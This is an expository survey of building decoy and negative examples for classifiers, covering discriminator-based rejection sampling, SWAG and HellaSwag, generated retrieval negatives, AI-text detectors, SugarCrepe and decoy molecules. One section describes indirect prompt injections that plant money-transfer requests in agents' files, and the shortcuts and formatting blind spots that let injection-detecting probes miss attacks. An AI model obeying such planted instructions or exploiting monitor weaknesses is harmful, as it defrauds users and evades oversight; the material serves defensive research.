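Rejection sampling requires only the ratio of a message's probability in real traffic to q(x), its probability under the language model. Developers can compute q(x) with the model, but they can't measure the probability in real traffic directly, because they have only a collection of messages, most of which occur once. They can instead estimate the ratio with a second classifier, called a discriminator.

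They mix equal numbers of real and generated texts and train the discriminator to output D(x), the probability that text x is real. In the mixture, real copies of x occur in proportion to p(x) and generated copies in proportion to q(x). The best possible output is therefore

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

and rearranging gives

D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = p(x) / q(x)

For short messages in the example, D is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, so the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. For long messages, D is 0.125, so the ratio is 0.125/0.875 = 1/7. The discriminator can learn both values of D from samples alone. If the mixture holds twice as many generated texts as real ones, D/(1 − D) is half the true ratio, so the developers double it.

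The discriminator estimates whether a text is real or generated, while the classifier under test predicts its category. A generated text may therefore get a high D because it looks real, even if the classifier labels it correctly.

Azadi and colleagues applied the idea to images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator and a discriminator against each other. After training, they used the discriminator to filter the generator's images. The discriminator computes a raw score s and converts it to a probability with D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the ratio is e^s. The chance of keeping an image is e^(s − s_max), where s_max is the highest score any image can get.

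Their procedure for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had three steps:

1. The original discriminator's scores couldn't be read as probabilities, so they added a final layer and trained it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images.
2. They scored 10,000 generated images and took the highest score as s_max, raising it whenever a later image scored higher.
3. They kept or discarded each new image at random according to its score.

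The third step, in its exact form, rejected almost every image, because 98.9% of them had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving. Azadi and colleagues therefore introduced a constant, γ, that multiplies every image's odds of survival by e^(−γ). They set it separately for each batch so that an image at the 80th percentile had an even chance. With this adjustment, the best-scoring images all have a chance close to 1, however much their ratios differ, so the survivors no longer follow the target exactly. *Self-Diagnosing GAN* (2021) also used the 80th percentile.

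The filter reduced the mismatch between real and generated images, but most of it remained. On ImageNet, the filter lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of this mismatch, from 18.2 to 17.1. The Inception Score, which rewards images that are varied and easy to recognise, rose more, from 52 to 61. The rejected images were harder to assign to a category, which suggests that the filter was better at removing malformed images than at restoring the right proportions of each kind of image.

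### Where the estimate goes wrong

Rejection sampling uses the discriminator's exact probabilities, so accuracy alone isn't enough. A D of 0.99 implies a ratio of 99, and a D of 0.999 implies 999. The second text is therefore about ten times as likely to survive as the first, even though the two outputs would look equally confident in most applications. A discriminator trained on few examples can also memorise the real ones and give them extreme scores. Azadi and colleagues defend using an imperfect discriminator mainly with their results, and they guess that stopping short of the optimum reduces memorisation.

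A discriminator may also fail to detect a difference completely. *Correcting Diffusion Generation through Resampling* (2023) points out that when images are generated from captions, a discriminator may fail to detect that an object named in the caption is missing, even though in theory it can correct any mismatch between real and generated images. Similarly, a discriminator that relies mostly on a message's style would let the wrong mix of topics through.

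M also grows quickly with the number of features on which the generator differs from the traffic. If there are ten independent features, each with a largest traffic-to-generator probability ratio of 3, M is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. At an error rate of 2%, a single decoy then takes about three million generations on average. Exact rejection sampling therefore rarely works on whole texts or images.

Developers can instead pick a smaller M and always keep texts whose ratio exceeds it. With M = 1 in the message example, the filter keeps every short message and one long message in seven. This keeps 40% of the output instead of 33%, but only 75% of the kept messages are short. Developers can also match only a few features, such as length and topic, and leave the rest as the generator wrote them.

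Neither compromise helps with inputs that the generator never produces. If 5% of real messages are in Portuguese and the generator writes only English, q is zero for those messages and no finite M is large enough. The filter can only remove texts, so the accepted texts will contain no Portuguese. Estimating M from the generator's output won't reveal the gap, because the missing messages never appear in it.

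An experiment by Azadi and colleagues shows the difference between removing bad samples and finding missing ones. They trained a GAN to imitate points arranged in 25 clusters. Filtering raised the share of points close to a cluster from 70% to 90%, but the generator reached an average of 24.8 clusters both before and after filtering.

Developers can look for gaps in the decoys by running the discriminator on real messages it wasn't trained on. If it classifies one kind of message as real with near certainty, the generator probably writes few or none of that kind. Developers then have to change the prompt or the generator, since a stricter filter would only discard more of the decoys they already have.

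### Introspective learning

The discriminator and the classifier under test can be the same network if the target distribution is the class that the decoys imitate. Jin, Lazarow and Tu (2017), in *Introspective Classification with Convolutional Nets*, used this to make an image classifier produce its own training examples. Write P(+|x) for the classifier's probability that image x belongs to the class. With equal numbers of members and non-members, Bayes' rule gives

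p(x|+) = [P(+|x) / (1 − P(+|x))] · p(x|−)

Here p(x|+) is the distribution of members and p(x|−) is the distribution of non-members. The factor in brackets is D/(1 − D) again, because a classifier trained on members and non-members is also a discriminator between them. If it assigns an image a 90% probability of being a member, the image's weight is multiplied by nine. If the probabilities were exact, reweighting the non-members this way would give them the same distribution as the members.

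The classifier's probabilities are only approximate, and Jin and colleagues use their errors to improve it:

1. They train a first classifier on the labelled data.
2. They start from images of random noise and give more weight to those that the classifier considers likely members. Images drawn from the result are called pseudo-negatives.
3. They add the pseudo-negatives to the training data as non-members and retrain the classifier.
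4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy on held-out data stops improving.

Rejection would be impractical in step 2 because almost no image of random noise looks like a handwritten digit. Instead, the program gradually changes the pixels in the direction that raises the classifier's score. Stopping as soon as the classifier accepted the image, waiting for high confidence, and running for a fixed number of steps all gave similar results.

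As a control, Jin and colleagues also trained classifiers with plain random noise as the extra non-members. The table shows test errors for classifiers that choose among all the categories at once:

| Images | No additions | Random noise | Pseudo-negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.77% | 0.77% | 0.72% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 12.38% | 11.94% | 11.46% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.01% | 1.99% | 1.95% |

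The gains are small, and on the photographs random noise achieved almost half of the improvement. Training took about twice as long.

The method had a larger effect on deliberately altered digits. An attack that changed each pixel slightly produced 5,111 images that fooled the ordinary classifier, and only 3,134 of these fooled the introspective one. That comparison favours the introspective classifier, because the attack was aimed at the ordinary one. But when Jin and colleagues aimed the same attack at the introspective classifier, only 2,679 images fooled it, so it does seem harder to fool in this way.

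The algorithm labels every pseudo-negative it generates as a non-member, and no one checks these labels. This is safe while the images look like noise but becomes less safe as they improve. Jin and colleagues show that if the classifier improves in each round, the pseudo-negatives move closer to the real members. They warn that adding more pseudo-negatives may eventually make the classifier worse, and they use the held-out data to decide when to stop.

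Someone building a generator wants images that nobody can distinguish from real ones. In *Introspective Generative Modeling*, Lazarow, Jin and Tu (2017) reweight the previous round's pseudo-negatives instead of starting from noise each time, so the corrections accumulate. They use a sequence of 60 to 200 classifiers and continue until the images match the training data. Someone building a classifier can run much the same loop, but has to stop before the decoys become indistinguishable from real images.

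### Adversarial filtering

A program can't change a sentence by tiny amounts as it can a pixel. Adversarial filtering instead generates a large pool of texts in advance and repeatedly exchanges easy ones for harder ones. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to build 113,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday events. Each question gives the start of a video caption, such as a woman sitting down at a piano on stage, and four possible endings. In the test questions, the right ending comes from the real caption and a language model wrote the three wrong ones.

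Earlier datasets had used wrong answers written by people, whose habits of wording often gave the answer away. Zellers and colleagues tried to remove such cues as follows:

1. A language model writes 1,023 different endings for each caption, and the program provisionally assigns nine of them to the question.
2. The program splits the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trains a filter model on the training part to distinguish real endings from generated ones.
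3. In the test part, it looks for easy wrong endings, which the filter model scores below the real ending. It replaces two of them per question with endings from the pool that score higher.
4. It makes a new random split, trains the filter model again, and continues until the model's accuracy stops falling.

The filter combined four small models based on style, including sentence length, word choice and predictability of wording. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Accuracy dropped substantially only when the filter used all four models; fooling the one based on predictability and length wasn't enough.

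Adversarial filtering combines the error filter and the resemblance filter, because the wrong endings in SWAG are also machine-written. A model can pick the right ending just by recognising human writing, so any trace of the generator acts as a source shortcut, a cue that reveals where an example came from. Unlike rejection sampling, adversarial filtering always selects the higher-scoring ending. This works like a cutoff that keeps rising, so the selected wrong endings needn't follow the distribution of real ones.

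A generated ending may score highly because it is a good ending. Crowd workers rated 33% of the generated endings as likely continuations, compared with 80% of the real ones. Zellers and colleagues therefore had workers compare each real ending with five generated ones. They didn't use a generated ending as a wrong answer if the worker ranked it best or called it gibberish.

When SWAG was released in August 2018, the best model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of five people got 88%. BERT soon reached 86%. HyperAI's table of published results, *Common Sense Reasoning On Swag*, lists two later models above the human score, RoBERTa at 89.9% and DeBERTa at 90.8%.

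#### Why SWAG fell and how HellaSwag replaced it

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT on altered versions of SWAG to find out how it had done so well. When BERT was given only the four endings, without the caption, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 74.8%, so it could still usually pick the ending a person had written. When the words of each ending were also shuffled, it still got 60.4%, more than the best model at SWAG's launch had scored on intact questions.

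They then ran adversarial filtering again with BERT as the filter. BERT's accuracy on endings from SWAG's original generator never fell below about 75%, however many endings the program exchanged. On endings from GPT, a stronger language model, it fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The original generator had produced too few endings that BERT would mistake for human writing, so no selection rule could have fixed the dataset.

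HellaSwag uses GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the filter. Its 70,000 questions come from video captions and WikiHow how-to articles. On the WikiHow questions, filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, because longer endings give more chances to spot the generator's mistakes. Longer endings also help people, and Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences, a length at which people answered easily but BERT did poorly.

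Filtering collects mislabelled decoys, as happened with the short video captions. BERT scored 25.5% on the filtered captions, but people scored only 60% because many of the selected "wrong" endings were sensible. Over several rounds, workers marked realistic endings for replacement, and the developers kept only the 25,000 captions on which workers agreed most. Human accuracy rose to 94%, but BERT's accuracy rose as well, so part of the original difficulty had come from wrong labels.

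At launch in 2019, BERT-Large scored 47.3% on HellaSwag and people scored 95.6%. Zellers and colleagues extrapolated that machines would need a billion hours of pretraining on a single graphics processor to match people, unless the algorithms improved. Large models have since closed the gap:

| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 95.6% |
| Best model at launch | 59.2% | 47.3% |
| Later models | up to 90.8% | about 95% to 96% |

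*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports a score of 95.5% on HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions. LLM Reference's *HellaSwag*, which collects published scores, lists 96.4% for a model that saw ten solved examples first, and 99.1% from Cloudflare, which posed the questions in a different format. The benchmark still separates smaller models. In *Think Twice* (2026), which compares small models that have not been trained to follow instructions, scores range from 67% to 81%.

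But high scores on HellaSwag don't require much understanding of the situations described. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the question text and found that on average 68% of models' predictions stayed the same. Without that text, all ten models they tested answered the same 18% of questions correctly. Memorised answers probably don't explain the unchanged predictions, since many of them were wrong.

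Flaws in the endings are a better explanation. Chizhov and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, inspect every validation question and checked a sample of its judgements against people's. It found grammatical errors or typos in 24% of the right endings, and in at least one wrong ending for 69% of the questions. Some of that difference arises because each question has three wrong endings. In 85% of the questions, at least one wrong ending contained something implausible in any context, such as advice to choose seats of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

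The filter had removed the cues that BERT could use in 2019, but later models use others. Zellers and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind when they filtered the WikiHow questions with BERT-Base, which is a third the size of BERT-Large. BERT-Large scored 63% on those questions, compared with about 41% when it had served as the filter. A text that fools one classifier may be easy for the next, so it is also hard to tell whether a filtered test set compares models fairly.

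### When decoys match the class exactly

If stronger generators and filters keep removing the differences between decoys and the class they imitate, eventually there is nothing left for a classifier to learn. Let p₊(x) be the distribution of genuine members and q(x) that of the decoys, in equal numbers. For each input, the best a classifier can do is choose whichever source is likelier, which gives an accuracy of

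½ · Σ max(p₊(x), q(x))

In the earlier message example, where real messages are the class and length is the only visible feature, the best accuracy is ½(0.9 + 0.7), or 80%. If the decoys had the same mix of lengths as the class, it would be ½(0.9 + 0.1), or 50%. When q equals p₊ for every input, any classifier has 50% accuracy, whatever its size or training. The discriminator's output is then ½ everywhere, which is also the theoretical end point of training a GAN.

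Adding such decoys to the training data harms the classifier. With one decoy for each member, it learns to give every member a probability of 50%. With three, it learns 25%, so at the usual cutoff it rejects all the genuine members too.

In some tasks the text alone determines the category, as when a classifier has to decide whether a sentence contains a person's name. Any sentence with a name is a member of the class, so a filter for exact resemblance to the class would reject every true non-member and keep only mislabelled members. Developers who want usable decoys have to match selected features, such as length and topic, and leave the category out of the match.

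In other tasks, the category depends on something outside the text. Two people may send the same words, one as a threat and the other as a joke between friends. Both labels can be correct, but no classifier given only the words can tell the messages apart. It would also need the rest of the conversation or the sender's identity.

Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Data Augmentation*, argue that negative examples are most informative when they lie close to the real data without overlapping it. They tested this by giving a GAN's discriminator altered photographs as additional fakes, then measuring the Fréchet Inception Distance of the generator's images, where lower is better:

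| Additional fakes | Distance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6 |
| Photographs altered with random noise | 18.7 |
| Photographs cut into pieces and rearranged | 12.6 |
| Photographs flipped left to right | 124.3 |

The rearranged photographs kept their local detail but no longer showed a coherent scene, so the discriminator had to learn what a whole picture looks like. A flipped photograph is usually still an ordinary photograph, so labelling it as fake penalised the generator for making realistic images.

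## Matched decoys: keeping everything the same except the category

Suppose developers train a classifier to recognise threats, using 1,000 threats written by people and 1,000 harmless messages that a language model wrote to resemble them. In this invented example, 80% of the language model's messages end with a courteous line, compared with 5% of the threats. A classifier that checks only for a courteous last line gets 87.5% of these examples right. On real traffic, it flags nearly every harmless message as a threat, because people rarely end their messages with a courteous line.

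The courteous line is a source shortcut, like the traces of machine writing in SWAG's wrong endings. Adding more decoys from the same generator only strengthens the classifier's reliance on it. A test set built the same way can't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too.

To remove the shortcut, developers match the features that should not matter and vary the one that defines the category. Let s stand for the features that should not matter, such as length, topic and style. The match is complete when

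P(s | member) = P(s | non-member)

With equal numbers of members and non-members, a classifier that sees only s is then right half the time. Developers can check this by training such a classifier, since any accuracy above 50% on new examples comes from a shortcut. The equation has to hold for the features in combination, not just for each one separately. If short threats are about money and long ones about family, while short decoys are about family and long ones about money, length and topic each match, but the combination still distinguishes decoys from threats.

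Unlike an exact match, this leaves the category free to differ, so a classifier still has something to learn.

### Generated negatives in document retrieval

A retriever is the part of a search engine that finds documents relevant to a query. It turns every text into a vector and ranks documents by s(q, d), the cosine similarity between the vectors of query q and document d. During training it sees each query with one relevant document, d⁺, and several irrelevant ones, the negatives. A common loss, InfoNCE, is

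loss = −log [ e^(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / (e^(s(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(s(q, dᵢ)/τ)) ]

where the sum runs over the negatives and τ is a small constant. The loss falls as the relevant document becomes more similar to the query than the negatives are.

Developers usually mine hard negatives by taking documents from the collection that rank highly for the query but aren't labeled relevant. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could write better ones. They trained a retriever with 0.6 billion parameters on roughly 9,000 to 10,000 queries from each of four datasets. Each query had 15 mined negatives, 3 generated ones, or some other combination. The table shows NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. The first dataset contains Chinese web searches and the others contain English questions.

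| Negatives in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random real documents | 66.48 | 54.49 | 76.70 | 53.56 |
| Mined | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated, simple prompt | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Generated, improved prompt | 34.58 | 11.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Mined and generated, simple prompt | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| Mined and generated, both repairs | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

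A retriever trained only on negatives that a language model wrote from a simple prompt scored near zero on three datasets and 6.82 on the fourth. The relevant documents in training all came from the real collection, so the retriever could succeed by recognising machine-written text. This doesn't help in a search, where all the documents are real.

Mixing three generated negatives with the 15 mined ones helped slightly on one dataset and hurt on the other three. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the mixture did worse than random documents.

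To find out why, Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 queries from the Chinese dataset and clustered all their texts by vector similarity. Queries, relevant documents and mined negatives shared clusters, but about 24% of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained only generated negatives. Which ones do so seems to be random. Over three runs of the generator, 1,085 queries had negatives in such clusters in at least one run, but only 281 had them in all three.

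A language model classed 89% of the isolated texts as generic, encyclopedia-like content, compared with 64% of the other generated negatives. The better negatives more often named a specific wrong person, thing or date, which keeps a text close to the query but makes it useless as an answer.

Training also made the generated negatives ineffective. In InfoNCE, the influence of each negative depends on its weight, which is its own term e^(s(q, dᵢ)/τ) divided by the whole denominator. Here τ was 0.05, so a negative whose similarity to the query is 0.1 lower than another's has about a seventh of its weight. Zhang and colleagues followed the average weights through successive checkpoints, or saved stages of training:

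| Checkpoint | Weight of a generated negative | Relative to a mined one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 0.037 | 1.28 |
| 30 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| 80 | 0.00004 | 0.005 |

Generated negatives were harder than mined ones at first. The retriever learned to recognise them between checkpoints 20 and 30, and by checkpoint 80 their weight had fallen more than a thousandfold, while mined negatives stayed hard.

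The mixture did worse than mined negatives alone, so the generated negatives seem to have harmed training rather than merely stopped contributing to it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to "gradient drift". They report that the gradients from generated negatives, meaning the parameter changes these examples produce, stayed large but pointed less and less in the direction that improves relevance judgments. This part of the diagnosis is less convincing. With InfoNCE, a negative's gradient is proportional to its weight, so it is hard to see how the weight of generated negatives could collapse while their gradient grew relative to that of mined negatives.

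### Repairing the texts and the training

Their method, CausalNeg, has two parts. The first changes how the language model writes negatives. It treats relevance as a list of requirements, all of which a document must meet:

1. The model reads the query and the relevant document and lists what makes the document a good answer.
2. It plans ways to break one requirement while keeping the others. If the query asks what a certain enzyme does, the negative might describe a related enzyme, or the right enzyme's structure instead of its function. If the query concerns 2019, the negative might describe 2017.
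3. It writes the new document, with three mined negatives as models of style. The prompt tells it to rewrite one of these where possible, keeping its style and even its noise.

Steps 1 and 2 vary the feature that defines the category, and step 3 matches the other features. The share of generated negatives in clusters of their own fell from 24% to 3%. The generated negatives' average similarity to the query fell from 0.631 to 0.516, close to the 0.529 average for mined negatives.

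The retriever still scored almost nothing on two datasets when it trained on the better texts without any mined negatives (the "improved prompt" row of the first table). The remaining difference in style, however small, separated every negative from every relevant document.

The second part therefore changes the training loss. For each query, the program turns the similarities of all 18 negatives into probabilities that add up to 1. It then adds two terms to the loss. One rewards high entropy among the generated negatives' probabilities, and the other is a balance penalty:

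(total probability of generated negatives − 3/18)²

Since 3 of the 18 negatives are generated, the penalty is zero when they receive their proportional share of one sixth. The retriever is now penalized if it pushes all the generated negatives far from the query. These terms adjust only the generated negatives' vectors, so they don't affect what the retriever learns from real documents.

Entropy is highest when the three probabilities are equal, which happens when the three similarities are equal, yet Zhang and colleagues describe the entropy term as spreading generated negatives over the range of similarities. The balance penalty probably does more than the entropy term to bring the two sources together.

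With both repairs, the mixture beat mined negatives on all four datasets, by 1.9 points on average. Zhang and colleagues also tested each repair separately on TriviaQA. The new texts alone scored 57.61 and the new loss alone scored 57.11, so either repair recovered the loss from simple mixing and added a small gain. Together they scored 59.02, which rose to 60.65 with ten generated negatives per query instead of three. All these results come from one small retriever, and other generators may leave different traces.

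### Clean twins and look-alikes

A source shortcut can involve features other than style. An AI agent that reads emails and files for its user may encounter an indirect prompt injection, which is text where an attacker has planted instructions, such as a request to transfer money. Some developers screen for these injections with a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the agent's internal activations. The probe sends suspicious text to a slower second check, so each false alarm adds a delay.

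Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined how developers train and test these probes. They collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models in AgentDojo, which simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. In the standard procedure, the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negatives are the other moments of the same attacked runs. Positives and negatives therefore differ in when they occur and how much the agent has just read, as well as in the injection.

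The usual measure is AUROC (also called AUC), the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. Kale and Vishwanath then trained a classifier on just seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three giving the lengths of texts. Without the activations or the words, it still scored 0.91 to 0.98. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86.

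A fair test has to hold position constant. Kale and Vishwanath built several versions of the same moment in the same task. In one banking task, for example, the agent opens a bill that it has to pay:

| Version | What the bill contains | Formatted block | Attacker's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | a block signed with the user's name, asking for a money transfer | yes | yes |
| Clean twin | only the bill | no | no |
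| Look-alike | the same block, announcing that a meeting has moved | yes | no |
| Plain-text attack | the request for a transfer, without the block | no | yes |

A monitor should flag the real attack and the plain-text attack. It cannot identify them by position or formatting, because each occurs equally often with and without the request. When the seven-number classifier had to separate real attacks from clean twins, its AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. It still performed better than chance because an injection makes the text longer.

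Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins, look-alikes and plain-text attacks to the training data, along with the other moments of runs without an attack. They tested the probes on new tasks, first in applications that the probes had seen in training and then in unfamiliar ones. As a further test, they replaced the injection with a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. No probe trained on these. The table shows the percentage of each version that the probes flagged at the default threshold, as medians over the six models:

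| | Standard probe, familiar | Matched data, familiar | Standard probe, unfamiliar | Matched data, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Look-alikes | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instructions | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Plain-text attacks | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

The probe trained on matched data was also trained with a different recipe. A probe trained with that recipe on the standard data still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications, so most of the improvement came from the data.

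Adding one kind of example at a time showed which shortcut each removes. These are false alarms in familiar applications:

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| With as many clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| With clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

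Clean twins mainly remove the position shortcut, and look-alikes remove the formatting shortcut. The third row is the most useful for anyone building a dataset because it shows that the matching mattered more than the extra data. The same number of harmless examples helped much less when they came from the wrong positions.

In unfamiliar applications, the matched probe flagged 58% of plain-text attacks, down from 95% with the standard probe. However, the standard probe also flagged 82% of harmless instructions there, so it barely distinguished them from attacks. The matched probe flagged only 15% of harmless instructions. It also ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. It flagged fewer attacks because its scores were lower overall and the threshold had not been adjusted for the new applications.

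Adjusting the threshold doesn't always favour the matched probe. Kale and Vishwanath also measured what share of the attacks that had fooled the agent each probe would flag. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal text in the training applications, the matched probe caught 82% in unfamiliar applications and the standard probe caught 80%. When they set the threshold on the new application's own traffic, the matched probe caught 74% and the standard probe caught 87%. A threshold that strict is higher than the scores of most clean twins, so the standard probe doesn't flag them, which hides much of its weakness.

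Matching also left some shortcuts in place. All the look-alikes in training used one attack format. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other formats, such as a line beginning with "TODO:", the matched probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. AgentDojo also reuses one attacker account in each application, so a probe could learn to detect the account number. The matched data doesn't prevent this because none of the harmless versions contain the number.

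### Synthetic mirrors

A detector of AI-written text classifies text by its source, human or AI. It is supposed to learn the generator's style, but it can use topic and length as shortcuts. If developers collect human essays and ask a language model to write an equal number without specifying topics, the detector may learn which topics the model tends to write about instead of its style.

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram Labs avoids this. For every human text in the training data, a language model writes a "synthetic mirror" with the same topic and about the same length. For a review, the prompt gives the business name, the number of stars and the word count. For an essay, the model proposes a title for the human text, then writes a new essay under that title. Sometimes the model must continue from the original's opening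 sentences, which also brings the style closer.

The developers also remove obvious tells, such as the opening line "Sure, here is an essay". The generator does produce these tells, but a detector that relied on them would miss any AI text once someone deleted the first line.

Pangram combines mirrors with a mining loop:

1. Train a detector on 40,000 texts from each field, such as news or reviews, half of them human and half mirrors.
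2. Run it over a pool of millions of human texts and collect those it wrongly labels as AI-written, up to 10,000 per field.
3. Write a mirror of each one, add both versions to the training data, and retrain.
4. Repeat while the detector improves.

The mirrors in step 3 keep the new data balanced. If the developers added only the human texts, and many were formulaic product reviews, the detector could learn to label all such reviews as human.

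On human texts held out from the process, the false-alarm rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. Adding random training data had stopped helping long before, and even a million examples left accuracy at no more than 98%. But Emi and Spero don't separate the effects of the mirrors and the mining, and their before-and-after comparison covers only false alarms. A detector can lower those by calling more texts human, so the comparison would be more informative if it included the share of AI texts missed before and after. The company still uses mirrors. *DAMAGE* (2025), which deals with AI text altered to escape detection, builds its AI examples from the same kind of prompts.

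### Captions that give away the answer

Matching matters as much in a test set. Researchers test whether image models understand how the parts of a scene fit together by showing them a picture with two captions, such as "a girl in white facing a man in black" and the same sentence with the colours swapped. For years they made the wrong captions by rule, swapping or replacing words in the right one. The rules produced sentences like "The grass is eating the horse", which anyone can reject without seeing the picture.

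*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models on the captions without the pictures. One model scored plausibility and the other scored grammar, and each chose the caption with the higher score. On nine of ten existing test tasks, the text-only models beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text.

They built a replacement in three stages:

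1. ChatGPT rewrote each right caption into a wrong one that was still sensible and fluent.
2. People compared the new captions with the pictures and removed any that were accurate. Changing "child" to "girl", for instance, may leave a caption true.
3. A program balanced the remaining questions. For each question, it computed how far the right caption beat the wrong one on plausibility and on grammar. It then sorted the questions into a grid by these two gaps and made every cell the same size as its mirror image.

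In an invented example, both scores favour the right caption by certain margins in 300 questions and the wrong caption by the same margins in 100. The program would keep 100 of each, so the scores would no longer help predict the right caption. On the 7,512 questions that actually remained, both text-only models scored between 49% and 50%.

The new test also showed that one training method helped less than it had seemed to. Some developers had trained CLIP on wrong captions made by rule, much as the loop trains a classifier on decoys. On rule-made captions with one word or phrase replaced, Hsieh and colleagues found that this raised accuracy from 77% with ordinary fine-tuning to 95%, about the human level. On SugarCrepe's replaced captions, it raised accuracy only from 85% to 88%, while people scored 99%. Most of the apparent gain had come from learning to recognise captions made by rule.

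SugarCrepe matched right and wrong captions on two features, but they still differed on others. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a captioning model and tested it without pictures. It averaged 82% on SugarCrepe, while a standard CLIP model that was given the pictures averaged 73%. The captioning model did best, at 98% to 99%, on questions whose wrong caption contains an added object or attribute. Such a caption is usually longer than the right one, and SugarCrepe did not balance its questions for length.

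Passing the filter is also weak evidence of how other models will score, even closely related ones. The grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues used for balancing gets 46% on the questions with an added object, while two models from the same family get 88.5% and 96.6%. Zellers and colleagues had already seen a milder version of this problem when a larger BERT beat questions filtered with a smaller one. Udandarao and colleagues advise against relying on a filter at all and recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source, with both written by people or both generated by a model.

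### Decoy molecules

Chemists have worked on the same problem for longer. In virtual screening, a program ranks molecules by how well they are likely to bind to a target protein. To test such a program, researchers mix known binders, called actives, with decoys, which are molecules that presumably don't bind. If the actives are heavier than the decoys on average, a program can do well just by ranking heavy molecules higher.

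DUD-E, the most widely used test collection, tries to prevent this. *TMK-VS-Pred* (Junaid, Zeeshan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering 102 proteins and pairing each active with 50 decoys from a large database. The decoys match the active on six properties: weight, solubility in fat compared with water, electric charge, number of rotatable bonds, and two counts of possible hydrogen bonds. Their structures must also differ from the active's, because a molecule that is too similar might also bind.

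The matching was only approximate. Imrie, Bradley and Deane (2021), in *Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning*, trained a classifier on those six properties alone, with no information about the protein. For the median protein, it separated actives from decoys with an AUC of 0.81. Because a database has a limited number of molecules, often none closely matches an active on all six properties.

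Their program, DeepCoy, builds new molecules instead of searching for existing ones. It learned from pairs of molecules with similar properties and different structures, and it constructs a decoy from an active one bond at a time. The developers generate 1,000 candidates for each active and keep the best matches. They measured the mismatch on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 0.5 is complete separation:

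| Properties compared | DUD-E decoys | DeepCoy decoys selected on those properties |
|---|---|---|
| The original 6 | 0.166 | 0.032 |
| A wider set of 27 | 0.222 | 0.041 |

DUD-E's decoys match the actives less closely on the wider set of properties, which includes some that DUD-E's designers hadn't tried to match. With DeepCoy's decoys, the AUC of the six-property classifier fell from 0.81 to 0.67. That is still well above the chance level of 0.5, partly because the actives for one protein often resemble each other. For example, all 63 actives for one target have similar ring systems, and better decoys can't make those actives more varied. Imrie and colleagues warn that their decoys may also contain new, unnoticed biases.

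The new decoys were harder for a conventional screening program too. AutoDock Vina, which estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein, had an average AUC of 0.70 with the original decoys and 0.63 with DeepCoy's. The program may have been benefiting from mismatched properties in the original decoys, or some of the new decoys may bind to the protein. The second explanation seems less likely because DeepCoy's decoys were on average no closer in structure to the actives than the old ones.

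Junaid and colleagues tested how matched decoys affect training. They trained models to find molecules that bind to an enzyme of the tuberculosis bacterium, using either DeepCoy decoys or random molecules from a database, and tested every model on both kinds. Models trained and tested on random decoys had the highest scores, but most did badly on DeepCoy decoys. Models trained on DeepCoy decoys did well on both. The best design, a neural network, had a combined score over the two test sets of 0.90 when trained on DeepCoy decoys and 0.50 when trained on random ones.

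Nobody has tested either kind of decoy against the enzyme in a laboratory. Junaid and colleagues had measurements for 388 inactive molecules, but they assumed that the thousands of decoys don't bind. A model that ranks a decoy as a likely binder may therefore be right.

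## Imitating real users and attackers

Developers can match only the features they think of, as the unbalanced caption lengths in SugarCrepe showed. A generator that learns from a sample of real texts can also pick up features that nobody listed. It learns to imitate attackers if people wrote the sample to fool a classifier, or users if the sample comes from ordinary traffic.

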